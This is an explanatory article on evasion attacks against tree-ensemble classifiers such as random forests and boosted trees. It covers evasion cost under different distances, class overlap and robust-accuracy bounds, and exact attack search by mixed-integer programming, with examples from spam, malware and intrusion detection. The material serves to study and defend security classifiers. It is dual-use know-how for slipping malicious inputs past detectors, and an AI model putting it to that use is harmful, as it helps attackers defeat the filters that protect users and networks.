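# Evasion attacks on tree-ensemble classifiers and the overlap of decision regions between classes

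## Tree ensembles, evasion and the meanings of overlap

A tree ensemble is a classifier that combines the outputs of many decision trees. The main kinds are random forests, whose trees vote on a class, and gradient-boosted trees, whose trees each add to a score. Both suit tabular data, where an input is a list of numbers such as a file's size, the number of links in an email or the duration of a network connection. Researchers have used both to build intrusion detectors and phishing filters.

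An evasion attack changes an input to a trained classifier so that the classifier assigns it the wrong class. For example, a spammer might reword a message until the filter passes it. The difficulty of an attack depends on how far the input lies from the nearest input that the model puts in another class. Overlap between classes may shorten this distance, depending largely on what "overlap" means. Authors use the word for properties of the data, of the trained model and of pictures of either, and only some of these are relevant to that difficulty.

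### How trees cut the input space into boxes

Each internal node of a decision tree holds a feature and a threshold. An input goes to the left child if its value for that feature is at most the threshold, and to the right child otherwise (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, 2019). The input moves down the tree until it reaches a leaf, which holds the tree's output, either a class or a number.

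The inputs that reach one leaf fill an axis-aligned box, the leaf box. The root's box is the whole input space, and each split on the way down narrows the box along one feature. A leaf three splits deep therefore limits at most three features, and its box is unbounded along the rest. The leaf boxes of one tree cover the whole input space without overlapping.

An ensemble sends each input through all of its trees. In the original random forest, each tree votes for one class and the majority wins. The forest in the Python library scikit-learn instead averages the trees' class probabilities, according to scikit-learn's *1.11. Ensemble methods*. The two rules can give different results. If three trees put the probability of "malicious" at 0.55, 0.55 and 0.1, the majority vote is malicious, but the average is 0.4, so scikit-learn's forest classifies the input as benign.

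Boosting builds trees one after another. *SHIELD-IDS* (2026), a design for intrusion detection, describes how XGBoost, a popular boosting program, does this. Each round adds the tree that most reduces the ensemble's remaining error, with a penalty on the number of leaves and the size of their values. The final score is a base value plus the contribution of every tree, as scikit-learn's *Ensembles* explains, and with more than two classes each round grows one tree per class. The trees do not have equal votes, because one leaf with a large value can outweigh several trees whose contributions have the opposite sign.

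For two classes, both kinds of ensemble classify an input by the sign of the sum of the leaf values it reaches; a forest is the case where every leaf holds +1 or −1. The sum cannot change as long as the input stays in the same leaf of every tree. In *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) call a set of leaves, one from each tree, an "output configuration" if their boxes have at least one point in common. In their example, an ensemble on age, height and body mass index, everyone under 40, shorter than 200 and with an index below 28 reaches the same three leaves and so gets the same output. The intersection of several boxes is again a box, so the ensemble divides the input space into boxes and its output is constant within each.

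An ensemble of T trees with L leaves each can have up to L^T pieces, each with a constant output (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020, *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*). A hundred trees with 16 leaves each could in principle produce about 10^120 pieces. The true number is lower because no input can satisfy the conditions for many combinations of leaves.

A small forest with two features, x1 and x2, each ranging from 0 to 10, illustrates all of this. Tree A votes malicious if x1 is above 4, tree B if x2 is above 5, and tree C if x1 is above 6. Three trees with two leaves each give eight combinations of leaves, but two are impossible because x1 cannot be both above 6 and at most 4, so six boxes remain.

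| x1 | x2 | Trees voting malicious | Class | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0 to 5 | none | benign | 20 |
| 0 to 4 | above 5 | B | benign | 20 |
| above 4, to 6 | 0 to 5 | A | benign | 10 |
| above 4, to 6 | above 5 | A, B | malicious | 10 |
| above 6 | 0 to 5 | A, C | malicious | 20 |
| above 6 | above 5 | A, B, C | malicious | 20 |

The malicious region covers 50 of the 100 units of area. The trees all give the same label only in the first and last boxes, so their labels differ on the remaining 60 units.

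### What an evasion costs

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, state the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. Given a classifier c, an input x and a distance d, find the input x′ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x') \neq c(x).$$

The smallest value of d is the evasion cost of x. When d comes from a norm, Yang and colleagues call this value the robustness radius. Robust accuracy is the share of samples that the model classifies correctly and that an attacker with a given budget cannot push into another class.

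The choice of d determines what counts as a small change. L0 distance is the number of features changed, regardless of how much each one changes. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, L2 is their Euclidean length, and L-infinity is the largest single change. Minimising L0 tends to change a few features by a lot, while minimising L-infinity changes many features slightly. If every feature is binary, L0 and L1 are equal, and L-infinity is 1 whether one feature changes or all of them do.

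The smallest change that moves an input into a given box can be computed one feature at a time. If a feature's value already lies within the box's interval, the change is zero. Otherwise, it is the gap to the nearer end. The chosen distance measure combines these changes into one number. With a single tree, the attacker can compute this distance for every leaf of another class and pick the closest, but for an ensemble the same search is NP-complete in general.

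In the forest above, all three trees vote malicious at (7, 6). Changing x2 alone doesn't evade the forest, because A and C still outvote B. Changing x1 alone works once x1 drops to 4, a change of 3. This is the smallest evasion under L0 because it changes only one feature. Under the other distances, the smallest evasion lowers both features by 1, to (6, 5), where trees B and C switch to benign. Its L1 distance is 2, its L2 distance is √2, or about 1.41, and its L-infinity distance is 1, whereas changing x1 alone has a distance of 3 under each.

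Compare that with two other malicious points. At (9, 6) the vote is just as unanimous. At (10, 1) tree B dissents.

| Start | Votes for malicious | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 6) | 3 of 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| (9, 6) | 3 of 3 | 1 | 4 | 3.16 | 3 |
| (10, 1) | 2 of 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The perturbations needed to evade the classifier at the two unanimous points differ by a factor of three under L-infinity, and the contested point requires the largest perturbation of the three. A vote tally records which side of each threshold the input is on, but not how far away the threshold is. The share of trees in agreement is therefore not a reliable safety margin, at least without a check against actual distances.

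The exact values depend slightly on the direction of the attack. The attacker in the example can stop exactly on the thresholds, since 6 is not above 6. An attacker going from benign to malicious has to pass the threshold by some tiny amount, and there is no smallest such amount. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore add a guard value of 0.0001.

A more serious limitation is that the formula compares only the two predictions and does not check whether x′ still belongs to the true class of x. This is usually harmless for spam, because the reworded message still advertises the same product. In images of digits, however, changing enough pixels turns a 2 into a 6. When Kantchelian and colleagues generated altered digits for training, they capped the attacker at 28 of the 784 pixels, reasoning that so few changes could not make one digit look like the other. Where real samples of both classes lie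 close together, the true class of x′ is unclear, and some "evasions" cross a boundary that the model has placed correctly.

The definition also counts an attack as successful if it barely crosses the decision boundary. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, point out that a defender can defeat such an attack by shifting the decision threshold slightly, so a careful attacker aims for a point that the classifier confidently mislabels. At (6, 5), tree A still votes malicious. If the defender flags anything with at least one malicious vote, an attacker starting from (7, 6) has to go on to (4, 5), and the L-infinity distance rises from 1 to 3. The drawback for the defender is that the forest now flags 80 units of area instead of 50.

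### What "overlap" can refer to

The decision region of a class is the set of all inputs to which the trained classifier assigns that class. Decision regions of different classes cannot overlap, because each input gets exactly one class. This holds even for a point exactly on a threshold, since a split sends values less than or equal to the threshold to the left. Regions can share a boundary or wind around each other without having any points in common. A claim that two decision regions overlap can therefore be true only if it refers to something other than decision regions in this sense.

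Class overlap usually refers to the data, and means that inputs of different classes occur at the same or nearly the same place in feature space. It exists before anyone trains a model. A newsletter and a spam campaign may have the same length and the same number of links and exclamation marks, and if those are the only features, no classifier can separate the two. Perfect accuracy is impossible when samples with different labels have identical coordinates. Without such ties it remains possible in theory, as Vos and Verwer observe in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021), though only as long as nobody moves the samples.

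When an attacker can perturb samples, two samples of different classes can conflict without being identical. A sample's perturbation range is the set of points the attacker can reach from it within the budget. Vos and Verwer model this range as a box that extends a set amount below and above the sample on each feature. Two samples of different classes form a conflicting pair if their ranges share a point. The attacker can move either sample to that point, and the classifier assigns the point only one class, which is wrong for one of the two samples. This holds for every classifier.

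Suppose the data contain a malicious sample at (7, 6) and a benign one at (5, 5), and the L-infinity budget is 1. The malicious sample can reach any x1 from 6 to 8 and any x2 from 5 to 7, while the benign one can reach 4 to 6 on both features. These ranges touch where x1 is 6 and x2 is between 5 and 6, so the pair conflicts. The three-tree forest misclassifies the malicious sample when it moves to (6, 5) and the benign one when it moves to (6, 6), where it gets two malicious votes. A better model could protect one of them, but no model could protect both. With a budget of 0.9, the conflict disappears, but the forest can still be made to misclassify the benign sample, which sits on tree B's threshold. Separation in the data makes a robust classifier possible but doesn't guarantee that training has found one.

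Tree disagreement is a separate phenomenon, in which the trees of one ensemble vote for different classes on the same input. People sometimes say that such an input lies where the trees' regions overlap, which is accurate if each tree counts as a small classifier with its own regions. The trees disagree over 60 per cent of the space in the example, even though the example involves no data. The input (10, 1) shows that trees can disagree where the evasion cost is high. Devos and colleagues also use "overlap" in a purely geometric sense, for leaves of different trees whose boxes intersect. Every input lies in one leaf of every tree, so leaves overlap in this sense everywhere, including where the trees agree.

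Decision regions can also interleave closely without sharing any points, so that a short path through the input space leaves one region, enters another and returns to the first. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) formally define this pattern as a glitch in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*. In a two-class model, a glitch consists of three inputs that differ in only one feature and lie within a small distance ε of each other, where the outer two receive one class and the middle one receives the other. Their example is a university that rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. For models with numerical outputs, they measure how abrupt a glitch is by dividing the smaller of the two jumps in output by the distance between the outer inputs.

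The forest in the example has no glitches because raising x1 or x2 never removes a malicious vote, so increasing either feature can't switch the classification from malicious back to benign. Changing a single tree can create a glitch. If C is replaced with a tree that votes malicious when x1 is below 3.9, and x2 is held at 6, the forest classifies x1 = 3.8 as malicious, 3.95 as benign and 4.1 as malicious. The benign strip is only 0.1 wide, and an attacker starting at 4.1 can evade detection by lowering x1 by 0.1. Chandra and colleagues found a similar glitch in an XGBoost model for breast cancer, along a feature that describes the concave points in the outline of cells, and three oncologists confirmed that it made no medical sense.

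Plotting can introduce another kind of overlap. When data with many features is projected onto two dimensions, points from different regions can appear together even though they are far apart in the full space. Dropping even one feature can cause this. In the example, the benign point (5, 2) and the malicious point (5, 8) have the same position when only x1 is plotted.

Some definitions of overlap depend on both the data and the model. *Boosting of Classification Models with Human-in-the-Loop Computational Visual Knowledge Discovery* (2025) defines an "overlap area" relative to a classifier, as the zone between a pure area of one class and a pure area of the other. This zone can differ between algorithms on the same data, and random forests need their own definition because their trees vote. Measuring the area with a linear model therefore gives little information about where a forest will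 be weak.

Yang and colleagues argue that nearby training points with opposite labels lead to convoluted decision boundaries, and that classifiers that predict locally, including trees, should be more robust where the classes are well separated. Chandra and colleagues report a count that complicates this intuition. They took a published boosted-tree model for ijcnn1, a standard dataset, and checked whether the prediction changed within distance ε of 2,200 randomly chosen test points. It did for 258 of them. In 35 of these cases, training points of different classes lay within the same distance, so the change of class had some basis in the data. In 137 cases, the nearby training points all had the same label. The remaining 86 had no pair of training points close enough to compare.

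Of the 172 cases that the training data could settle, about four in five were evasions that needed only a small change to the input and showed no visible class overlap. This result comes from one model on one dataset, and the absence of an opposite-class training point does not prove that no such input exists. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that class overlap is the main source of short evasion distances. Overlap may well be enough to make evasion possible with a small change, but a boosted model can evidently produce short distances without it.

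### Why the price of each change matters in security

In spam filtering, malware detection and intrusion detection, unlike in most uses of machine learning, the inputs come from people who want the classifier to fail. Biggio and colleagues give the standard examples from spam: senders disguise the words that filters look for, or pad the message with words from legitimate mail. If a spammer alters too many words, the message stops making sense to its readers, so the distance in the definition of evasion should reflect the attacker's effort.

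Some features are usually harder for an attacker to change than others. Kantchelian and colleagues allow a separate weight per feature in the L0 distance, and the other distances can be weighted the same way. In the three-tree example, keep the model and input the same but weight a unit change in x2 five times as heavily as one in x1. The move from (7, 6) to (6, 5), which was the shortest under unweighted L1, now has a distance of 6. The attacker does better to leave x2 alone and lower x1 by 3, for a distance of 3.

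An attacker who hides malicious code in a PDF file can add content but cannot feasibly remove it, according to Biggio and colleagues, and one addition may shift several features together. If x1 and x2 in the example can likewise only increase, no malicious input can evade the forest, because an increase never removes a malicious vote. The same forest looked fragile under plain L-infinity distance. A robustness radius measured with features free to move in any direction gives a lower bound on how far a real attacker must move an input, and for some detectors that bound may be very loose.

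The box structure also affects the method of attack. Many attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, the direction in which the output changes fastest. Inside a box the output of a tree ensemble is constant, so the gradient is zero, and *SHIELD-IDS* argues for adding tree ensembles to a detector partly for this reason. The protection is limited, because an attack can make changes large enough to leave the box without using a gradient. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tests an XGBoost phishing classifier against two attacks that work only from the model's outputs. One of them, ZOO, estimates gradients from small test changes, which reveal nothing if they stay inside the box. It had almost no success, and the classifier scored 0.977 on the paper's robustness index. Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps the ones that help, reduced the index to 0.372.

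*Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (2026) reports a similar pattern in intrusion detectors for the CAN bus, the internal network that connects a car's control units. In isolated cases, single decision trees, random forests and XGBoost missed more than 90 per cent of altered attack messages, and the gradient-based method PGD was prominent among the attacks responsible. PGD cannot run on trees directly, so its altered messages were presumably made using a differentiable model and worked on the trees as well. Extra trees, a variant that adds more randomness to the splits, typically held up better than the other shallow models.

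## How much evasion class overlap makes unavoidable

Every classifier must make at least one error on a conflicting pair. Real datasets may contain many such pairs, and one sample may conflict with several others, so counting pairs would overstate the number of unavoidable errors. For two classes, Vos and Verwer show how to find the smallest number of errors that any classifier must make. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy that applies to a single tree, a forest or a neural network.

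### Counting the errors that no model can avoid

The method treats the dataset as a graph in which each sample is a node and an edge joins each conflicting pair. Edges run only between benign and malicious samples, so the graph is bipartite. A matching is a set of edges that share no samples. Under attack, any classifier must get at least one sample wrong for each edge in a matching, and these errors are all different because the edges share no samples. The size of the largest matching is therefore a lower bound on the number of errors. Subtracting it from the number of samples gives the most that any classifier can get right under attack.

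Suppose six samples have a single feature, with benign samples at 1, 2 and 5 and malicious ones at 3, 6 and 9. Each sample can move by up to the budget in either direction, so a benign and a malicious sample conflict if they are at most twice the budget apart.

| Budget | Conflicting pairs | Largest matching | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | none | 0 | 6 of 6 |
| 0.75 | 2–3, 5–6 | 2 | 4 of 6 |
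| 1 | 1–3, 2–3, 5–3, 5–6 | 2 | 4 of 6 |
| 2 | 1–3, 2–3, 2–6, 5–3, 5–6, 5–9 | 3 | 3 of 6 |

Raising the budget from 0.75 to 1 doubles the number of conflicting pairs but does not change the ceiling, because the sample at 3 is in three of the four pairs and accepting an error on it resolves all three. At a budget of 2, the ceiling is 3 of 6, which a classifier that calls everything malicious also reaches, so no model can do better than one that ignores its input.

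The matching gives a lower bound on the number of errors. The proof that some classifier achieves this bound uses a vertex cover, a set of samples that includes at least one end of every edge. No two samples outside the cover conflict, so a classifier can label the whole perturbation range of each of them correctly. The number of errors therefore need not exceed the size of the smallest vertex cover. By König's theorem, the smallest vertex cover in a bipartite graph is the same size as the largest matching.

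To see why, we take a largest matching and start from every benign sample it leaves unmatched. We follow every edge to a malicious sample, then that sample's matching edge back to its benign partner, and continue until we reach no new samples. The malicious samples reached and the benign samples not reached form a vertex cover, because every edge from a reached benign sample leads to a reached malicious one.

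Each sample in this cover has a partner in the matching. The unreached benign samples have partners because the search started from every benign sample without one. Each reached malicious sample has a partner because otherwise swapping the matched and unmatched edges along the path to it would produce a larger matching. No two samples in the cover are partners, because reaching a malicious sample means also reaching its partner. The cover is therefore no larger than the matching, and it can't be smaller because it must include at least one end of every matching edge.

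At a budget of 1, for example, a largest matching pairs 1 with 3 and 5 with 6. The search starts at 2, goes to 3, returns to 1 and stops, so the cover is 3 and 5. A tree with a single split at 4 classifies the other four samples correctly wherever the attacker moves them.

A particular tree may not reach the ceiling. At a budget of 0.4, the data allow a perfect score, and a tree with splits at 2.5, 4 and 5.5 achieves it by getting all six samples right. A single split gets only five, because the malicious sample at 3 lies between benign samples at 2 and 5. More splits can also hurt. At 0.75, the three-split tree gets only the samples at 1 and 9 right, since the other four lie within 0.75 of a threshold, while the single split at 4 still gets four right. Overlap causes two of the larger tree's four losses, and its own thresholds cause the other two.

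The ceiling also does not determine which class the errors fall in, so unavoidable errors need not be successful evasions if the defender will accept false alarms instead. At a budget of 0.75, a detector that flags everything above 2 catches all three malicious samples wherever they move, and its two errors are on the benign samples at 2 and 5.

Benign senders don't usually try to be flagged. If only malicious samples move, a pair conflicts when its distance is at most the budget, not twice the budget, so the example has no conflicts at a budget of 0.75. The theorem covers this case because each sample can have its own perturbation range. A ceiling calculated with both classes moving is therefore too pessimistic for a spam filter facing the same budget.

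The ceiling varies widely between real datasets. Vos and Verwer scaled every feature to between 0 and 1 and computed the ceiling at different L-infinity budgets. A budget of 0.1 had no effect on the cylinder-bands dataset, but on blood-transfusion it lowered the ceiling to the score of a model that always predicts the more common class. Comparing training methods at either extreme would show very little, so for each dataset they chose three budgets where the ceiling lay in between. They also used solvers to find the most robust tree of a given depth. In some cases, a tree of depth 1 or 2 already matched the ceiling on the training data, so a forest could not do better there.

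Computing the ceiling is fast for two classes. Yang and colleagues propose a defence called adversarial pruning, which removes a smallest vertex cover from the training data. To find the cover, they cite a matching algorithm whose running time grows with the number of edges times the square root of the number of samples. With three or more classes, the graph is no longer bipartite and finding a smallest cover is NP-hard, though approximations exist.

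### From samples to distributions

A matching applies to a fixed list of samples, but a deployed detector receives new inputs from the same source. Without an attacker, the most accurate model is the Bayes classifier, which assigns each input its most probable class. Yang and colleagues define a robust counterpart, the r-optimal classifier, for an attacker who can move inputs by up to r.

For a given classifier, let S_j be the set of inputs that it assigns to class j and whose robustness radius is at least r. Its robust accuracy is

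$$\sum_{j} \int_{S_j} p(y=j \mid x)\, d\mu(x),$$

where μ is the distribution of inputs. Inputs outside these sets add nothing, whatever label they get. The robust sets of two different classes must lie at least 2r apart. If they were closer, some point between them would be within r of both and would need two labels. The r-optimal classifier uses the sets that maximise the sum under this condition, and assigns class j to everything within r of S_j. When r is 0, it is the Bayes classifier.

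Suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and 90 per cent of those between 4 and 5 are malicious, compared with 10 per cent elsewhere. The Bayes classifier flags the strip from 4 to 5 and is right 90 per cent of the time. Flagging the strip leaves a gap of width 2r on each side where an attack can change any input's classification, so robust accuracy is at most 0.9 − 0.36r. Flagging nothing gives 0.82 for every r. Once r exceeds about 0.22, the r-optimal classifier therefore flags nothing, and every malicious input in the strip gets through unmodified. An ordinary tree, trained only for accuracy, would still put the strip in its own leaf.

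The minimum error can also be written directly in terms of the two class distributions. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, and Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, prove versions of the same result. If the classes are equally common, with distributions p₀ and p₁, the lowest possible error against an attacker with budget ε is

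$$R^*_\varepsilon = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 - D_\varepsilon(p_0, p_1)\right].$$

The quantity D comes from optimal transport, which studies the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. Each portion of probability in one class is paired with an equal portion in the other. A pair scores 0 if its members are within 2ε of each other and 1 otherwise, and D is the lowest possible average score. In the six-sample example with a budget of 0.75, two thirds of the probability can be paired with a score of 0, so D is 1/3. The minimum error is also 1/3, which agrees with the two errors out of six found by matching. Bhagoji and colleagues note that for finite data their theorem is essentially König's theorem.

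When ε is 0, the formula gives the error of the Bayes classifier. At the other extreme, Pydi and Jog prove that no classifier does better than a coin toss if one class distribution can be turned into the other by moving each part of it by at most 2ε.

Bhagoji and colleagues calculate the exact minimum error for two normally distributed classes. With one feature, class means of −2 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the minimum error is 2.3 per cent without an attacker and 15.9 per cent with an attack budget of 1. With several features and an L-infinity budget, the attacker can shift every feature at once, so any feature whose class means differ by no more than twice the budget stops helping to separate the classes.

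Suppose the detector has twelve more independent features with class means of −0.5 and 0.5. They reduce the minimum error without an attacker from 2.3 to 0.4 per cent. Against an attacker with a budget of 0.5, the minimum error is 6.7 per cent with or without them. A detector that gets its accuracy from many weak signals may therefore lose most of it to an attacker who can shift all of them slightly.

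These bounds are harder to interpret when they are computed from real samples. Bhagoji and colleagues computed them using 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Neural networks trained to resist attacks had error rates above the lower bound, and the gap grew with the attack budget. The true gap may be larger, because a stronger attack could have caused more errors.

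Pydi and Jog found that the minimum error for two CIFAR-10 classes stayed at zero up to an L-infinity budget of 40/255. They warn that this doesn't mean a perfectly robust classifier exists for the true distributions, since a few thousand images are mostly far apart. When they spread each image into a cloud of heavy random noise, the minimum error at an L2 budget of 3 rose from 0 to 0.25. That much noise is artificial, but the result shows that the minimum error depends strongly on how the distributions fill the space between samples. The same caution applies to tabular data with many features.

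A minimum error can also change abruptly when the data barely change. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, give an example with three equally common classes at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and an L1 budget of 1. The attacker can bring all three to (0, 0), so the minimum error is 2/3. If the third class moves left by any amount, the attacker can no longer bring it to the same point as either of the others, and the minimum error falls to 1/3. In the six-sample example, the samples at 2 and 3 conflict at a budget of exactly 0.5, but would not if the sample at 3 were at 3.001.

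These jumps occur when distances between samples equal twice the budget. Such distances are rare for continuous measurements but common for counts and yes-or-no features, which are typical of security data. Kim and Kwon avoid the problem by replacing the fixed budget with a penalty that grows smoothly with distance, which lets them guarantee that a robust classifier fitted to n samples approaches the best possible one as n grows. The guarantee is weak in high dimensions because, with three or more features, the bound on the gap between the two classifiers shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where d is the number of features. With 20 features, halving the bound takes about a million times as many samples.

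### Separated classes can still need very large trees

When a dataset has no conflicting pairs at a given budget, some classifier is robust on all of it, but that classifier may not be a tree of practical size. Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, call data r-separated if samples of different classes are at least 2r apart in L-infinity distance. They prove that if such data has d features, each between −1 and 1, then some tree of depth at most 6d/r classifies all the training samples correctly and is robust around them. The construction cuts each feature into bins about r wide, so samples of different classes never share a cell of the resulting grid.

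The depth limit does not depend on the number of samples, but it is high. With ten features and r = 0.5, the limit is 120, and the number of leaves can grow exponentially with depth.

Some separated data need an enormous tree. In the parity problem, every feature is −1 or 1 and the class depends on whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Samples of different classes differ by 2 on at least one feature, the widest separation that the range allows. Even so, a tree with accuracy 0.5 + γ on d features needs a size of at least γ2^d. For 30 features and 60 per cent accuracy, that is more than 100 million. The tree must be this large because a leaf that fixes only some of the features contains equal numbers of both classes, so its prediction is no better than chance.

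With two features, parity is the XOR problem, and a tree with three splits solves it. Vos and Verwer used such a dataset to test GROOT and TREANT, two methods that build robust trees one split at a time. Neither method found a useful split, because no single feature is informative by itself. Vos and Verwer's own solver found the optimal tree, so a small robust tree did exist for this dataset.

A stronger form of separation requires a weighted sum of the features to separate the classes with a margin. Moshkovitz and colleagues show that at least one split on a single feature then does better than chance. A standard tree-building method can therefore reach a given accuracy with a tree whose size does not depend on the number of features. The tree may still be fragile, because an input that crosses the root's threshold ends up in a different subtree.

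### Measured distances between classes

Moshkovitz and colleagues also measured how well the classes are separated in 13 datasets, with numerical features scaled to between 0 and 1. Five contained samples with practically identical features but different labels. In a version of COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, they had to remove 32 per cent of the samples to eliminate such conflicts. By the matching argument, no classifier can label more than 68 per cent of that data correctly, even without an attacker. A standard decision tree scored 67 per cent on test samples, so overlap explains nearly all of its errors.

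In the datasets with only binary features, the closest samples of different classes are exactly 1 apart once ties are removed, and a tree with thresholds at 0.5 always has an evasion cost of 0.5. Comparing separation with evasion cost is more informative for the six datasets with numerical features and no ties. The last column below shows the average L-infinity evasion cost of a standard tree on test samples it classified correctly.

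| Dataset | Distance between closest samples of different classes | Half that distance | Mean evasion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ionosphere | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| heart | 0.13 | 0.065 | 0.23 |
| breastcancer | 0.11 | 0.055 | 0.23 |
| diabetes | 0.11 | 0.055 | 0.08 |
| bank2 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 0.12 |
| spambase | 0.000063 | 0.00003 | 0.00 |

Half the distance between the closest pair of samples from different classes is the radius within which some classifier could protect every sample. This radius is a poor guide to the average evasion cost because a single pair determines it. In bank2, the closest pair is 0.0004 apart, but the average evasion cost is 0.12. The matching ceiling is probably a better summary of overlap because it takes every pair into account.

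In Spambase, a collection of emails, class overlap makes some evasion or error unavoidable, but only on some emails. When two emails are nearly identical but belong to different classes, a tree must either misclassify one or let a small change evade it. The average email is not bound by this limit. The average change needed for evasion rounds to zero for an ordinary tree, but it was 0.04 for a tree trained to resist attacks, although accuracy fell from 92 to 87 per cent.

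Class overlap guarantees that some inputs are already misclassified or need only a small change to evade the classifier, but training can produce a model that is easy to evade even when the classes are well separated. In Ionosphere, a set of radar readings with 34 features, the classes are far enough apart for a classifier to protect every sample up to a radius of about 0.40, yet the standard tree's average radius was 0.15.

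One likely reason is that the L-infinity distance between two samples is their difference on the feature where they differ most, while a split may use any feature. Suppose the only benign sample is at (1, 1) and the only malicious one is at (9, 1.2), so they are 8 apart. Either sample must move about 4 to cross a split at x1 = 5, but only about 0.1 to cross a split at x2 = 1.1. Ordinary training scores a split only by the labels on each side, so these two splits score equally. A random forest usually considers only a random subset of the features at each split, so the safer split may never be available to some of its trees.

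## Computing the distance to the nearest region of another class

An ensemble divides the input space into regions of constant output, and each region is the intersection of one leaf box from each tree. The most direct way to find the shortest distance an input must move to evade the classifier, as Yang and colleagues describe, is to compute the closest point in every region of another class and keep the closest one. This is quick for a single tree, but a large forest usually has far too many regions to check.

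### Why large ensembles are hard to search

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that just finding an input with a positive score is NP-complete for tree ensembles. Proposed answers to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds answers quickly in every case. They proved this by converting 3-SAT, a well-known NP-complete problem, into a tree ensemble. A 3-SAT problem lists clauses such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true", and the task is to choose variable values that satisfy every clause.

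In the ensemble, each variable becomes a feature, and values above 0.5 stand for true. Each clause becomes a tree that tests the clause's three variables in turn. Exactly one path through the tree makes the clause false, which in the example is the path where a is false, b is true and c is false. If there are 13 clauses, the leaf at the end of this path has a value of −13 and the tree's other leaves have a value of 1. An input that satisfies every clause scores 13. An input that violates one clause scores 12 − 13 = −1, and each further violation lowers the score. A positive score therefore means that the input solves the 3-SAT problem, so a fast way to find such inputs would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

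The proof does not involve a distance, so the result applies to every measure of how much the attacker changes the input. An attacker who has a sample of the other class already knows one way to evade the model, though it may require a large change. Deciding whether a smaller change would work is still hard, because the same construction fits inside a small box around the attacker's input. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that ensembles trained on real data may be easier to search than ones built from 3-SAT problems.

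### An exact method

Kantchelian and colleagues write the search for the smallest change that evades the classifier as a mixed-integer linear program. Such a program minimises a weighted sum of variables, some of which must be whole numbers, under linear constraints. General-purpose solvers for these programs can rule out large groups of combinations without trying each one.

Each distinct split condition gets a predicate variable, which is 1 if the condition holds for the altered input and 0 if it does not. In the three-tree forest from the first section, let p1, p2 and q stand for "x1 is at most 4", "x1 is at most 6" and "x2 is at most 5". A value of 1 means a benign vote from tree A, C or B respectively. At the malicious input (7, 6), all three are 0. The cheapest evasion under L1 distance is the solution of

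$$\min \; p_2 + 2p_1 + q \quad \text{subject to} \quad p_1 \le p_2, \quad p_1 + p_2 + q \ge 2.$$

The constraint p1 ≤ p2 keeps the predicates consistent, because any x1 that is at most 4 is also at most 6. The mislabel constraint requires at least two benign votes. The objective adds up the sizes of the changes. Lowering x1 from 7 to 6 adds 1, lowering it further to 4 adds another 2, and lowering x2 from 6 to 5 adds 1. Only three combinations of predicate values satisfy both constraints.

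| p1, p2, q | Closest point | L0 | L1 | L2 squared | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | (6, 5) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (4, 6) | 1 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (4, 5) | 2 | 4 | 10 | 3 |

The L1 answer is 2, at (6, 5). For L0, the objective becomes p2 + q, because lowering x1 below 6 does not change any more features. The L0 answer is 1. For L2, the program minimises the squared distance, p2 + 8p1 + q. For L-infinity, the program adds a variable, b, that limits the change to each feature, and minimises b subject to p2 + 2p1 ≤ b and q ≤ b.

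The trees in this example have one split each, so the predicates determine the votes directly. Deeper trees also need leaf variables, one per leaf, which are 1 for the leaf that the input reaches and 0 for the others. Take a tree that tests whether x1 is at most 6 and, only if it is, whether x2 is at most 5. Let l1 be the leaf where both conditions hold, l2 the leaf where only the condition on x1 holds, and l3 the leaf for x1 above 6. The constraints are

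$$l_1 + l_2 + l_3 = 1, \qquad l_1 + l_2 = p_2, \qquad l_1 \le q \le 1 - l_2.$$

If x1 is above 6, p2 is 0, which forces l1 and l2 to 0 and l3 to 1. q can then take either value, since the tree does not test x2 on that path. The mislabel constraint multiplies each leaf variable by its leaf's value and requires the sum over all trees to cross zero.

The program can also include rules about which inputs are possible. Suppose a network detector records the protocol as three yes-or-no features for TCP, UDP and ICMP. A constraint that exactly one of them equals 1 stops the solver from returning a connection that uses two protocols at once.

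The program grows in proportion to the ensemble, but the solving time can grow much faster. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh timed the exact method on ordinary boosted trees under L-infinity distance in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*. It averaged 0.013 seconds per input on a small breast cancer dataset and 52 minutes per input on HIGGS, a physics dataset with 10.5 million training samples.

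### Evasion costs for handwritten digits

In 2016, Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven models that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s in MNIST. A random forest with 80 trees misclassified 0.20 per cent of the test images, and a boosted model with 1,000 trees misclassified 0.25 per cent. A neural network, a support vector machine and a model that combines many linear classifiers were about as accurate, while two plain linear models misclassified 1.5 per cent. The researchers picked 100 test images that all seven models classified correctly and looked for the smallest change to each image that would make each model misclassify it, under L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity distance.

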